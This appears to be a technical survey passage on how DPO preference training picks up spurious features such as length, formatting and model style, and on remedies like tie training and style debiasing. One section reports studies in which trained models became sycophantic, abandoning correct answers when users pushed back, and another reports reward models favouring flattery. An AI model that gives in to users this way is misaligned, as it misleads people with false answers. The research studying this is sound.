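The table shows two versions of a dataset of 1,000 pairs. In each pair, one response is better on a single core feature, and either that response or the other is longer. Each difference counts as +1 if the winner has more of the feature and −1 if it has less, and $\beta$ is 1. In both versions, the better response wins 80% of the time overall.

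| | Better response wins more often when longer | Better response wins equally often either way |
|---|---|---|
| Winner better and longer | 625 | 600 |
| Winner better and shorter | 175 | 200 |
| Winner worse and longer | 75 | 50 |
| Winner worse and shorter | 125 | 150 |
| Mean core difference, $\mu_c$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean length difference, $\mu_s$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average product, $\kappa$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
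| Core weight, exact fit | 1.228 | 1.386 |
| Length weight, exact fit | 0.381 | 0 |

In the unequal version, 750 pairs have one response that is both better and longer, and that response is preferred in 625 of them (83.3%). In the other 250 pairs, the better response is shorter, and it is preferred in 175 (70%). An exact logistic fit must reproduce both rates, so the core and length weights must add up to ln(625/125), or 1.609, and the core weight minus the length weight must be ln(175/75), or 0.847. This gives a core weight of 1.228 and a length weight of 0.381. If two responses were equally good, the policy would favour the longer one with 59% probability.

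The approximate formula gives a length weight of 0.267, which has the right sign but is 30% too low. The formula assumes small margins, and the margins here reach 1.6. Moya and colleagues found the same kind of underestimate in their simulations and derived a correction for it.

### When preferences depend only on core features

In the equal version, the better response wins 80% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. Winners are still longer on average and length still correlates with quality, so both of the theorem's conditions hold, but the length weight is exactly zero. The approximate formula also gives 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.

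The same happens whenever the probability of winning is exactly a logistic function of core features and the policy can represent that function. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's preference probabilities match the true ones, which the policy can achieve using core features alone. No other set of weights does as well, provided that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, which the theorem also requires.

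The paper's assumptions about people and data allow this case. It is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that depends only on core features, so spurious features don't affect preferences, as the paper assumes. The theorem excludes it only with the word "generically". It treats the averages in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as free to take almost any values, but exactly logistic preferences relate these averages in a way that makes the two routes cancel.

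Real preferences are unlikely to cancel this exactly. A dataset pools annotators who differ in consistency, and a mixture of different logistic curves is not a logistic curve. A model's core features also miss some of what makes a response good. If longer answers tend to be better in ways those features miss, length helps to predict the winner even though nobody values length itself. This could produce the win rates of 83.3% and 70% in the example. Annotators who like long answers could also produce them, but the paper assumes there are none.

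Stopping training early can also leave some weight on a spurious feature. In the equal version, the first gradient step raises the length weight half as much as the core weight, because $\mu_s$ is half of $\mu_c$. Later steps have to bring the length weight back to zero, and a short DPO run may end before they do.

One of the paper's simulations fits this account. Its labels followed a Bradley–Terry rule on core features alone, and the spurious features were correlated with the core ones. Over 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights overshot the predicted size, then drifted down but still ended above it. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to margins that grew too large for the approximation. The downward drift is also consistent with the weights slowly returning towards zero.

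### More data and a shifted target

To study what spurious weight does in a target domain, Moya and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that has the same features. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a policy gives to the correct verdicts in the target domain. Write $\theta^*_P$ and $\theta^*_Q$ for the best weights for the source and the target, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ source pairs. The shortfall on the target splits into two parts:

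$$J_Q(\theta^*_Q)-J_Q(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{J_Q(\theta^*_Q)-J_Q(\theta^*_P)}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{J_Q(\theta^*_P)-J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Their theorem's bound on the estimation part shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, apart from a small contribution from regularisation. It requires features and weights of limited size, small margins, and a target that does not vary too much in directions the source barely covers. The shift part doesn't depend on $n$.

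Suppose that, in the unequal version of the example, the better response still wins 80% of the time in the target domain but the length counts are reversed, so that 625 winners are better and shorter and 175 are better and longer. The policy's average loss rises from 0.491 on the source to 0.540 on the target. The best weights for the target, 1.228 and −0.381, would give a loss of 0.491, so the shift part is 0.049. Adding a million source pairs in the same proportions would not change it. A policy that ignored length would have a loss of 0.500 in both domains, so using length lowers the source loss by 0.010 and raises the target loss by 0.039.

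The paper also gives a quick estimate of the damage, which is half of $\beta$ times the spurious weight times the change in the mean spurious difference. In this example the estimate is 0.152, three times the true figure, mainly because it ignores the reversed correlation between length and quality. The policy would still rank the better response first in every pair, since 1.228 is larger than 0.381. A spurious weight of this size changes rankings only when the responses are close in quality or several spurious features act in the same direction.

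More data does help in the equal version, where the best length weight for the source is zero. Chance alone would typically leave the fitted length weight about 0.09 away from zero with 1,000 pairs, and about 0.009 away with 100,000. So the claim that extra source data can't remove spurious reliance is correct only if the best source weights themselves rely on a spurious feature.

This complicates one of the paper's demonstrations, in which Moya and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 200 to 50,000 pairs and tested them with the spurious features reversed. Source accuracy rose with more data, but target accuracy levelled off just below chance. The labels again followed a logistic rule on core features, so unlimited data should have removed the spurious weight. But Moya and colleagues also capped the norm of the weight vector at 1, which can create spurious weight by itself. In the equal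 version of the example, the same cap gives a core weight of about 0.99 and a length weight of about 0.14, instead of 1.386 and 0. The plateau may therefore be due as much to the cap as to the data.

A test with a small neural network had no such cap. The network's inputs were core and spurious features mixed together by a random nonlinear function. When the spurious correlations reversed, it ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and this barely changed between 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs. The labels depended on a hidden quality score, which the core features measured with a noise scale of 1.0 and one shortcut feature measured with a noise scale of only 0.15. A network trained to predict the winner should rely on such a feature, and more source data would not change that.

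### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose using ties to counter the weight a model puts on spurious features. Ties are pairs of equally good responses that differ in those features. A developer picks the winner of each tie at random and adds the pair to the ordinary preference data. The DPO loss stays the same.

Because the responses match on core features, the margin on a tie comes only from spurious weight. With random labels, the average loss on the tie is

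$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin. This is lowest at $m=0$. Take a tie between a long and a short response when the length weight is 0.381. If the long response gets the winning label, the gradient pushes the length weight up with a strength of 0.41. If the short one does, the gradient pushes it down with a strength of 0.59, because the loss penalises a wrong prediction more than it rewards a correct one. Over many ties the weight shrinks towards zero, and then the pushes balance.

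Adding 500 such ties to the unequal version of the example cuts the length weight from 0.381 to 0.199. The core weight rises from 1.228 to 1.296, although no tie acts on it directly. This brings it closer to 1.386, the weight it would have if the policy ignored length.

For the approximate model, the paper gives an upper limit on how much spurious weight remains:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

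Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ are the average squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If 30% of the data are ties and $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, at most 32% of the spurious weight remains. This limit assumes that these differences are equally large in every spurious direction and that adding ties doesn't strengthen the combined push from the mean difference and the correlation.

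In the neural network test, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up 25% of the data. The benefit was small when there was little data and estimation error dominated.

The language model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 5,000 synthetic pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. At test time, this correlation stayed the same, disappeared or reversed. The table shows the share of test pairs for which the model chose the better hotel. In the runs with ties, ties made up 30% of the training data.

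| Training data | Same correlation (%) | No correlation (%) | Reversed correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With ties of low spurious contrast | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With ties of high spurious contrast | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

The runs with ties had about 2,100 more training pairs than the run without, but the extra data can't explain the whole gain, since ties with high contrast beat the same number of ties with low contrast by nearly 10 points in the reversed test. In a separate series of runs, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up just 10% of the data, and reached 86.4% when they made up 50%.

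Oddly, the table shows that the model trained on high-contrast ties did better with reversed correlations than with none. A model that didn't use the spurious details should score the same on both tests, and one that still relied on them slightly should do worse on the reversed test. The training may have overcorrected, leaving the model with a slight bias against new buildings and large lobbies, or the two test sets may have differed in difficulty.

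Training on ties did not reduce source accuracy here, but the theory doesn't include a method for finding them. If developers know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect several, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while keeping the content the same. Near-ties also worked in the experiments, as long as the responses differed much more in spurious features than in quality. Biased judgments of what counts as a tie are a bigger problem. If annotators overrate long answers, the pairs they call equal will contain long answers that are slightly worse than the short ones. Training on those pairs would teach the policy to give length the same weight relative to quality that the annotators do.

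### Choosing which ties to train on

Some ties reduce spurious weight much more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) gives a method for picking the most useful ties from an existing pool. It first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone, then scores each tie by its influence, which is the predicted fall in the model's spurious reliance if the tie were added to training with a small weight. Reliance here is the average squared contribution of spurious features to the margins on source pairs.

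The influence of a tie is the product of the strength and direction of its push. The strength is zero if the trained model is indifferent between the two equally good responses, grows with the margin the model gives one over the other, and eventually levels off. The direction depends on how the spurious weights would move once the core weights had readjusted, and some ties would increase reliance on spurious features. For small weights the influences add up, so the best set of 100 ties is the 100 with the highest influence.

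In log-linear simulations, the predicted influence had the same sign as the measured change for 99.8% of ties. But computing the prediction requires gradients, an estimate of the loss's curvature, and a way to measure spurious reliance. The paper therefore also tests a simpler rule that picks the ties with the largest margins in absolute value. This needs only the probabilities that the model and its reference assign to each response. If the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, this rule is the best on average among those that use only margins.

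The table shows accuracy under reversed correlations for this rule and for random selection. For the emoji task, the experimenters took real pairs of a safe and an unsafe response and inserted blue diamond emojis, usually putting more in the safe response.

| Setting | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties needed for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear policy | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | about 1,500 |
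| Hotels, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 300 | more than 750 |
| Emojis, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 500 | more than 750 |

With 500 ties each, selection by margin reached 92.1% on hotels, against 74.6% for random selection, and 68.4% on emojis, against 59.3%. Accuracy under reversed correlations can also rise because a model has learned the opposite shortcut, so Moya and colleagues added tests in which the spurious features carried no information. Selection by margin still did better on hotels, at 92.9% against 85.7%, so its gain did not come only from learning the opposite shortcut. A single run with Alibaba's larger Qwen3-4B showed the same advantage. Without ties, Qwen relied on the spurious hotel details even more than Llama did, scoring 12.7% under reversed correlations against Llama's 30.5%.

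In these experiments, adding the whole pool of ties to training lowered source-domain accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% for the log-linear policy and from 96.1% to 92.6% for Llama on emojis, but made almost no difference on hotels. Some loss is expected because a spurious feature that predicts the winner in the source domain improves accuracy there.

Instead of retraining from the start, developers can add the ties and continue training a model that has already gone through DPO. For Llama, this worked better than retraining when there were few ties and worse when there were many. With 100 hotel ties chosen by margin, continued training reached 67.3% accuracy under reversed correlations and retraining reached 55.9%. With all 2,000 ties, continued training reached 80.2% and retraining reached 95.3%. The emoji task showed the same pattern. The choice made almost no difference for the log-linear policy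 and the small neural network. After continued training on all the hotel ties, Llama separated equally good hotels slightly more strongly than it had before seeing any ties, so its better accuracy did not mean it had stopped using the spurious details.

Selection reduces the number of ties in training, but developers still need a pool to select from. The pools in these experiments held 500 to 2,000 ties, all made by changing a feature known to be spurious. The earlier paper suggested that developers who don't know the spurious feature could pair up responses written for other prompts. The later one points out that such responses generally differ in core content too, so its theory doesn't cover them. Imperfect ties would be a particular problem for selection by margin, because a model may give two responses very different rewards when one really is better, and the rule would pick those pairs.

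## Experiments that plant or trace misleading features

In the tie experiments, the researchers knew which hotel details were misleading because they had written them into the data. Other teams have planted features in more ordinary tasks, or have traced a trained model's unwanted behaviour back to the preference data. Such studies can show that DPO handles misleading data worse than SFT or online training does, but more often they show only that DPO learns misleading features from such data.

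### Planted words, dates and answer ranges

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO and KTO. They built nine datasets, each with one planted pattern, and made two versions of each, one with the pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. This produced 162 trained models.

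In some datasets, the correct responses contained an irrelevant word or date and the rejected ones did not. In others, the correct responses covered only a narrow range. For example, every correct answer to a maths problem might lie between 1 and 5, or every chosen answer to a question about a document might be "no answer". The tests used a wider range of questions than the training data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, first at 10% contamination and then at 90%.

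| Task and planted pattern | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, extra word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, extra word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents, extra date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
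| Documents, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

The two remaining instruction tasks were too hard for every method, with average accuracy between 0% and 13%.

DPO and KTO beat SFT by 11 to 26 points in maths, but SFT did best on document questions, except when 90% of the chosen answers were "no answer". Increasing the contamination often made no difference, and SFT even gained 10 points in maths when nearly all the training answers were between 1 and 5.

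In Shuieh and colleagues' experiments, DPO's accuracy on documents stayed near 30% whichever pattern the data contained, and it barely changed when the pattern became nine times as common. Across all nine datasets, DPO's accuracy never changed by more than about 3 points. Contamination hurt SFT most, with losses of 36 and 12 points on two of the document datasets. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that DPO and KTO do worse on documents because they overemphasise tokens that correlate with correctness.

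A simpler explanation is that DPO changed the models very little. SFT used a learning rate nearly seven times DPO's and three passes through the data instead of one. The models had already been trained to follow instructions and could probably solve most of the maths problems, so SFT may have damaged a skill that DPO preserved. On documents, SFT may have taught the models a form of answer they lacked. The models' scores before training would show whether this explanation is right, but the results don't include them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that planted features mislead DPO more than SFT, and it didn't test any online method.

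### Preference pairs written by two fixed models

Misleading features also get into preference data without anyone planting them. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipe pairs responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model, so it needs no judge. It relies on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two models even when neither is outstanding. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) point out that two models differ in many ways besides quality.

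Take a feature such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's responses. Now suppose a classifier sees only whether each response has bullet points. It guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both or neither have them. If the two models write independently, its accuracy is

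$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If the rejected model uses bullet points more often, the classifier can reverse its guess, so in either case its accuracy is one half plus half the absolute difference between the two models' rates of bullet-point use.

If bullet points appear in chosen responses at a rate of 0.8 and in rejected responses at a rate of 0.3, only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The remaining 38% are ties, and the classifier gets half of these right. Its accuracy is therefore 56% + 19% = 75%, although it does not use the content of either response.

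The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so adding more pairs from the same two models would leave the accuracy at 75%. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. If the chosen model uses bullet points 50 percentage points more often in maths and 50 points less often in coding, the overall difference may be zero, but a classifier that recognises the subject would still be right 75% of the time.

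With a larger pool of models, what matters is the average difference over all pairs. This can shrink towards zero if a model that uses many bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, but it doesn't vanish if better models tend to use more bullet points.

DPO won't necessarily give weight to a feature just because it predicts the winner, since the theory of spurious weight has an exception for labels that quality fully explains. Data from a fixed pair of models will rarely meet that exception, because the larger model's response is labelled the winner even when the smaller model's is better. Any mark that identifies which model wrote a response then helps to predict the label, even for a student that can judge quality perfectly.

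To measure the damage, Curci and colleagues took the preference data made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. The responses in this data came from many models, and a language model had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those from five fixed pairs of models, one pair at a time. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The fixed pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. Six other models also gained less from a fixed Qwen pair than from the original data, and three got worse.

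Students trained on the fixed pairs nevertheless appeared to be learning well. Their implicit rewards favoured the chosen response more often than those of students trained on the original data, a difference of about 27%. This would be expected if they had found an easy way to tell the two writers apart.

Length was one such way in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response was longer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. But the OLMo2 pairs had no such bias towards length and did just as badly. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of the models' maths answers, such as bold text, numbered lists and how they marked the final result. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one. For a single yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals the accuracy in the formula.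 The classifier's AUROC was 83% for one pair and 100% for another, which they had included as an extreme case.

They didn't remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect. In a further test, they drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, rather than a judge, to decide which response counted as chosen. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks.

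| Model trained | Fixed pairs, average of five | Nine models, no judge | Original data, many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three models, the wider pool recovered between 16% and 39% of what the fixed pairs had lost. Most of the recovery came from IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9 points on IFEval but lost 3 on school maths. IFEval was one of the benchmarks used to rank the nine models, so the chosen responses came from models that were good at it. This could explain part of the gain.

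The repair may have been incomplete because six of the nine models still wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, and their habits continued to predict the label. The judge may matter too, since it can reject a large model's bad answer. All the students trained with DPO, so the study compares datasets and does not show whether SFT or online training would have done better.

### Sycophancy passed on through neutral data

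A fixed pair can also pass on behaviour that never appears in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then challenged each correct answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

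Half the DPO data came from the recipe that pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on that half alone raised the rate to at least 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The swap also made the student worse in general. Its accuracy on the full question set dropped from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to name an option.

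Surprisingly, Qwen3-32B itself gave in to only 13.6% of challenges, far fewer than its student. The DPO loss explains how this can happen. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen response in a pair is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two models give to a response. This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with the log of the ratio as the reward. DPO therefore rewards whatever C does more often than R, relative to how often R does it. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to just 0.6% of challenges, so the larger model did so about 22 times as often.

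Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of models and found that the log of the ratio between the paired models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to 45% of challenges and its rejected partner, Llama-3.2-1B, to 24%. Their student gave in to only 22%.

The training data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with several turns, and only 11 of roughly 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact. When just one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response won only 10.6% of the time, so the data explicitly favoured disagreeing. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it, while training on a random 75,000 pairs from the Qwen half produced nearly all of it.

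The behaviour may be narrower than the word "sycophancy" suggests. Several of the challenges order the model to correct itself, so a student that had only become more obedient would also score higher. DPO made OLMo-3-7B yield to vaguer challenges, but the model already yielded when the user named a particular wrong option, switching 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after.

This study does find a difference between DPO and SFT on the same data. SFT on the chosen responses raised the sycophancy rate to 21%, an increase less than half the size of DPO's. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO and ORPO, raised it to between 32% and 45%. SFT only imitates the model that wrote the chosen responses, whereas DPO and these six methods also push away from the model that wrote the rejected ones, which exaggerates the difference between the two.

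DPO does not always have this effect. The official version of Tülu 3, another open model, trained on responses that a judge had picked from a large pool, and its rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. DPO on the Qwen pair's responses to the same prompts instead raised the rate to 27%. The study provides little evidence about online training. A reinforcement learning stage after DPO left OLMo-3-7B's rate at 33%, but that stage rewarded verifiably correct results and did not use a reward model fitted to these pairs. The best fit for such a reward model would be the same log-ratio.

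### Rejected answers that are correct

A different mismatch arises when the chosen responses are reference answers and the rejected ones are the model's own attempts. Developers may do this to correct a model's mistakes, but many of the attempts are correct. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on synthetic texts about 265 long articles and built preference pairs from questions about them. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in length, format or wording.

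Before preference training, the model answered 56.21% of multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly from memory. After DPO with the original learning rate, its best score was 52.77%. Lower learning rates and filtering brought accuracy back to about the starting level, and KTO did no better.

Their remedy is to reverse the pairs in which the rejected answer is correct, so that it becomes the preferred one. If a share $p$ of the rejected answers are wrong, the reversed pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$. With 300 pairs, of which 100 have a wrong rejected answer, those 100 push the model 100 units towards the style of the reference answers. The other 200, reversed and weighted by one half, push it 100 units back, so the effects on style cancel and the model is still trained to correct errors. The cancellation is exact only at the first step of training, and only if the difference in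 style is the same in every pair.

With this change, accuracy rose to 59.17%, and the best results of three runs averaged 58.55%. Dropping the pairs with correct rejected answers gave 55.82%, because the remaining 100 pairs still push the model towards the reference style and no other pairs counter them. Tie training also uses pairs that differ only in style but labels them at random, while Yamamoto and Kawahara label them all in the opposite direction.

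The effect was larger on a test of facts that have changed over time, where 85% of the rejected answers were correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.885 before preference training, 0.738 after ordinary DPO and 0.982 after the modified version. Each score comes from a single run, but two other base models showed the same ordering.

Ordinary DPO lost accuracy on the material it was trained on, so misleading pairs can do harm even without a change of domain. In the main comparison, DPO and KTO both fail on badly built pairs, and DPO succeeds once the style signal is balanced. The comparison includes no online method and no SFT on the same reference answers.

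### Length bias

Length was the first misleading feature that researchers studied closely in DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred responses in two common datasets were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, and 38 against 35 for Reddit summaries). Models trained on these datasets with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average.

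They added a length term to the margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\text{margin}+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the winner is longer, the extra term already explains part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the weight on the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.38 if the winner is 50 tokens longer, and rises to 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

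Answers became much shorter with the new term. Among models with similar average answer lengths, those trained with it had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison models kept answers short through a larger $\beta$, which also limits useful changes. Park and colleagues note that online RLHF also makes answers longer, so their results don't show that DPO is worse.

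*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes length bias as a structural weakness of methods like DPO. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so length can affect it directly. The paper cites measurements by Park and colleagues in which a DPO model's implicit reward correlated little with length on the preference data but substantially on the model's own responses. Checking the reward on held-out pairs from the same source as the preference data would therefore miss the problem.

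Later attempts to correct for length have had mixed results. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, a method that compares equal numbers of tokens from both responses reached 57.32%, better than ordinary DPO but below the 59.17% reached by balancing style as a whole. Curci and colleagues divided the log-ratios by length in all their runs, but the fixed pairs still did badly. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its loss significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, though this also weakened the effective $\beta$.

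*BA-DPO* (2026) treats the problem as a bias towards some attribute that annotators share. It fits a parameter for how much each annotator favours that attribute, then trains the model without that part of the preference. Developers have to name the attribute first, which is easy for length but much harder for a habit like giving in to vague challenges.

### The same problem in explicit reward models

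Explicit reward models also pick up misleading features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2026), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of responses: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the output of a strong reward model (+0.36). Further training on examples that targeted these features reduced the models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

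Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied how reward models transfer between datasets. A small model learned from the labels in a source dataset, then labelled more source pairs for a larger model. They tested the larger model on other datasets with the same focus as the source, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Transfer was poor, and their explanation is that training moves the model's internal representations towards features specific to the source.

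To test a remedy, they penalised the larger model when its representations of responses drifted from those it had before training. For one Llama reward model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the penalty raised its margin over its small teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 improved too. Stopping training early or keeping the weights close to their starting values helped less on Anthropic's data, although keeping the weights close did better than the penalty on a second target. Even with the penalty, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 remained 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data.

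These results are consistent with representations being pulled towards the source, but they don't show that this caused them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also differ in prompts, response styles and annotators' standards. With ordinary training, the larger model still beat its teacher in 22 of 24 transfers.

With ordinary training, the larger models averaged 6.37 points below the ceiling on unseen datasets, which was set by models trained on those datasets' original labels. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of this gap to the small model's labelling errors, so better labels would have closed little of it. The other 5.22 points remain when a reward model learns from accurate source labels, so a developer who replaced DPO with PPO and a reward model trained on the same source could see a similar shortfall.

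## Why the reward inside a DPO model depends on exact wording

Explicit reward models also learn features specific to their training data, but they usually rank unfamiliar responses slightly better than the implicit reward of a DPO model trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues measured the difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They used accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, which would be 50% for random guessing.

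They trained both kinds of reward from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from Chatbot Arena (public conversations with two chatbots at a time), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, or UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses by many models. They tested each reward on its own source and on five other datasets. In two further settings, they changed only the responses or only the prompts. Over these five shifted settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the explicit one on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The table shows the results for each training dataset, averaged over the three models.

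| Training data | Source, implicit (%) | Source, explicit (%) | Other datasets, implicit (%) | Other datasets, explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The two rewards were about equally accurate on source data. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate on average for all nine combinations of model and training data, by 1 to 5 points. But changing the data lowered accuracy by more than that, about 10 points for the explicit reward and 13 for the implicit one, so most of the drop occurs whichever reward is used.

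There were exceptions on individual datasets. For example, when the smallest model was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit reward on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset.

### How one training pair changes each reward

The difference is puzzling because both rewards can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trace the difference to how each reward uses the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers, $h$, that the network computes from the text so far. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

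An explicit reward model computes its reward as the inner product $u\cdot h(x,y)$ of one list of weights, $u$, and the representation of the whole prompt and response, $h(x,y)$. A language model has a separate list of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and compares $h$ with each list to get the probability of each next token. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the response, relative to the reference model.

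To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed and train only the weights. Suppose one gradient step uses a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. The explicit reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ then changes by

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x',y')=\eta\,g\;h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the sigmoid factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The inner product with $h(x,y_w)$ is large if the new response $y'$ has a similar representation to the chosen response $y_w$, and this raises the reward of $y'$. Similarity to the rejected response lowers it. If the two inner products are 0.9 and 0.2, the reward rises by $0.7\,\eta g$, even if $y'$ and $y_w$ have no words in common.

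The implicit reward changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x',y')\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{j,k}\rho_{jk}(y_w)\;h'_j\cdot h^{w}_k-\sum_{j,k}\rho_{jk}(y_l)\;h'_j\cdot h^{l}_k\Big]$$

Here, $h'_j$ is the representation of $x'$ and the tokens of $y'$ before position $j$, while $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ represent $x$ and the tokens before position $k$ in the chosen and rejected responses. The sums run over all pairs of positions, so a 100-token new response and a 100-token chosen response together contribute 10,000 terms. One factor of $\beta$ comes from the definition of the implicit reward and the other from the gradient.

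The inner products still measure similarity, but each one now has a coefficient $\rho$ that depends on the tokens themselves. For a training response $v$, which is either $y_w$ or $y_l$, it is

$$\rho_{jk}(v)=\mathbf{1}[y'_j=v_k]-\pi(y'_j\mid x,v_{<k})-\pi(v_k\mid x',y'_{<j})+\sum_t \pi(t\mid x',y'_{<j})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<k})$$

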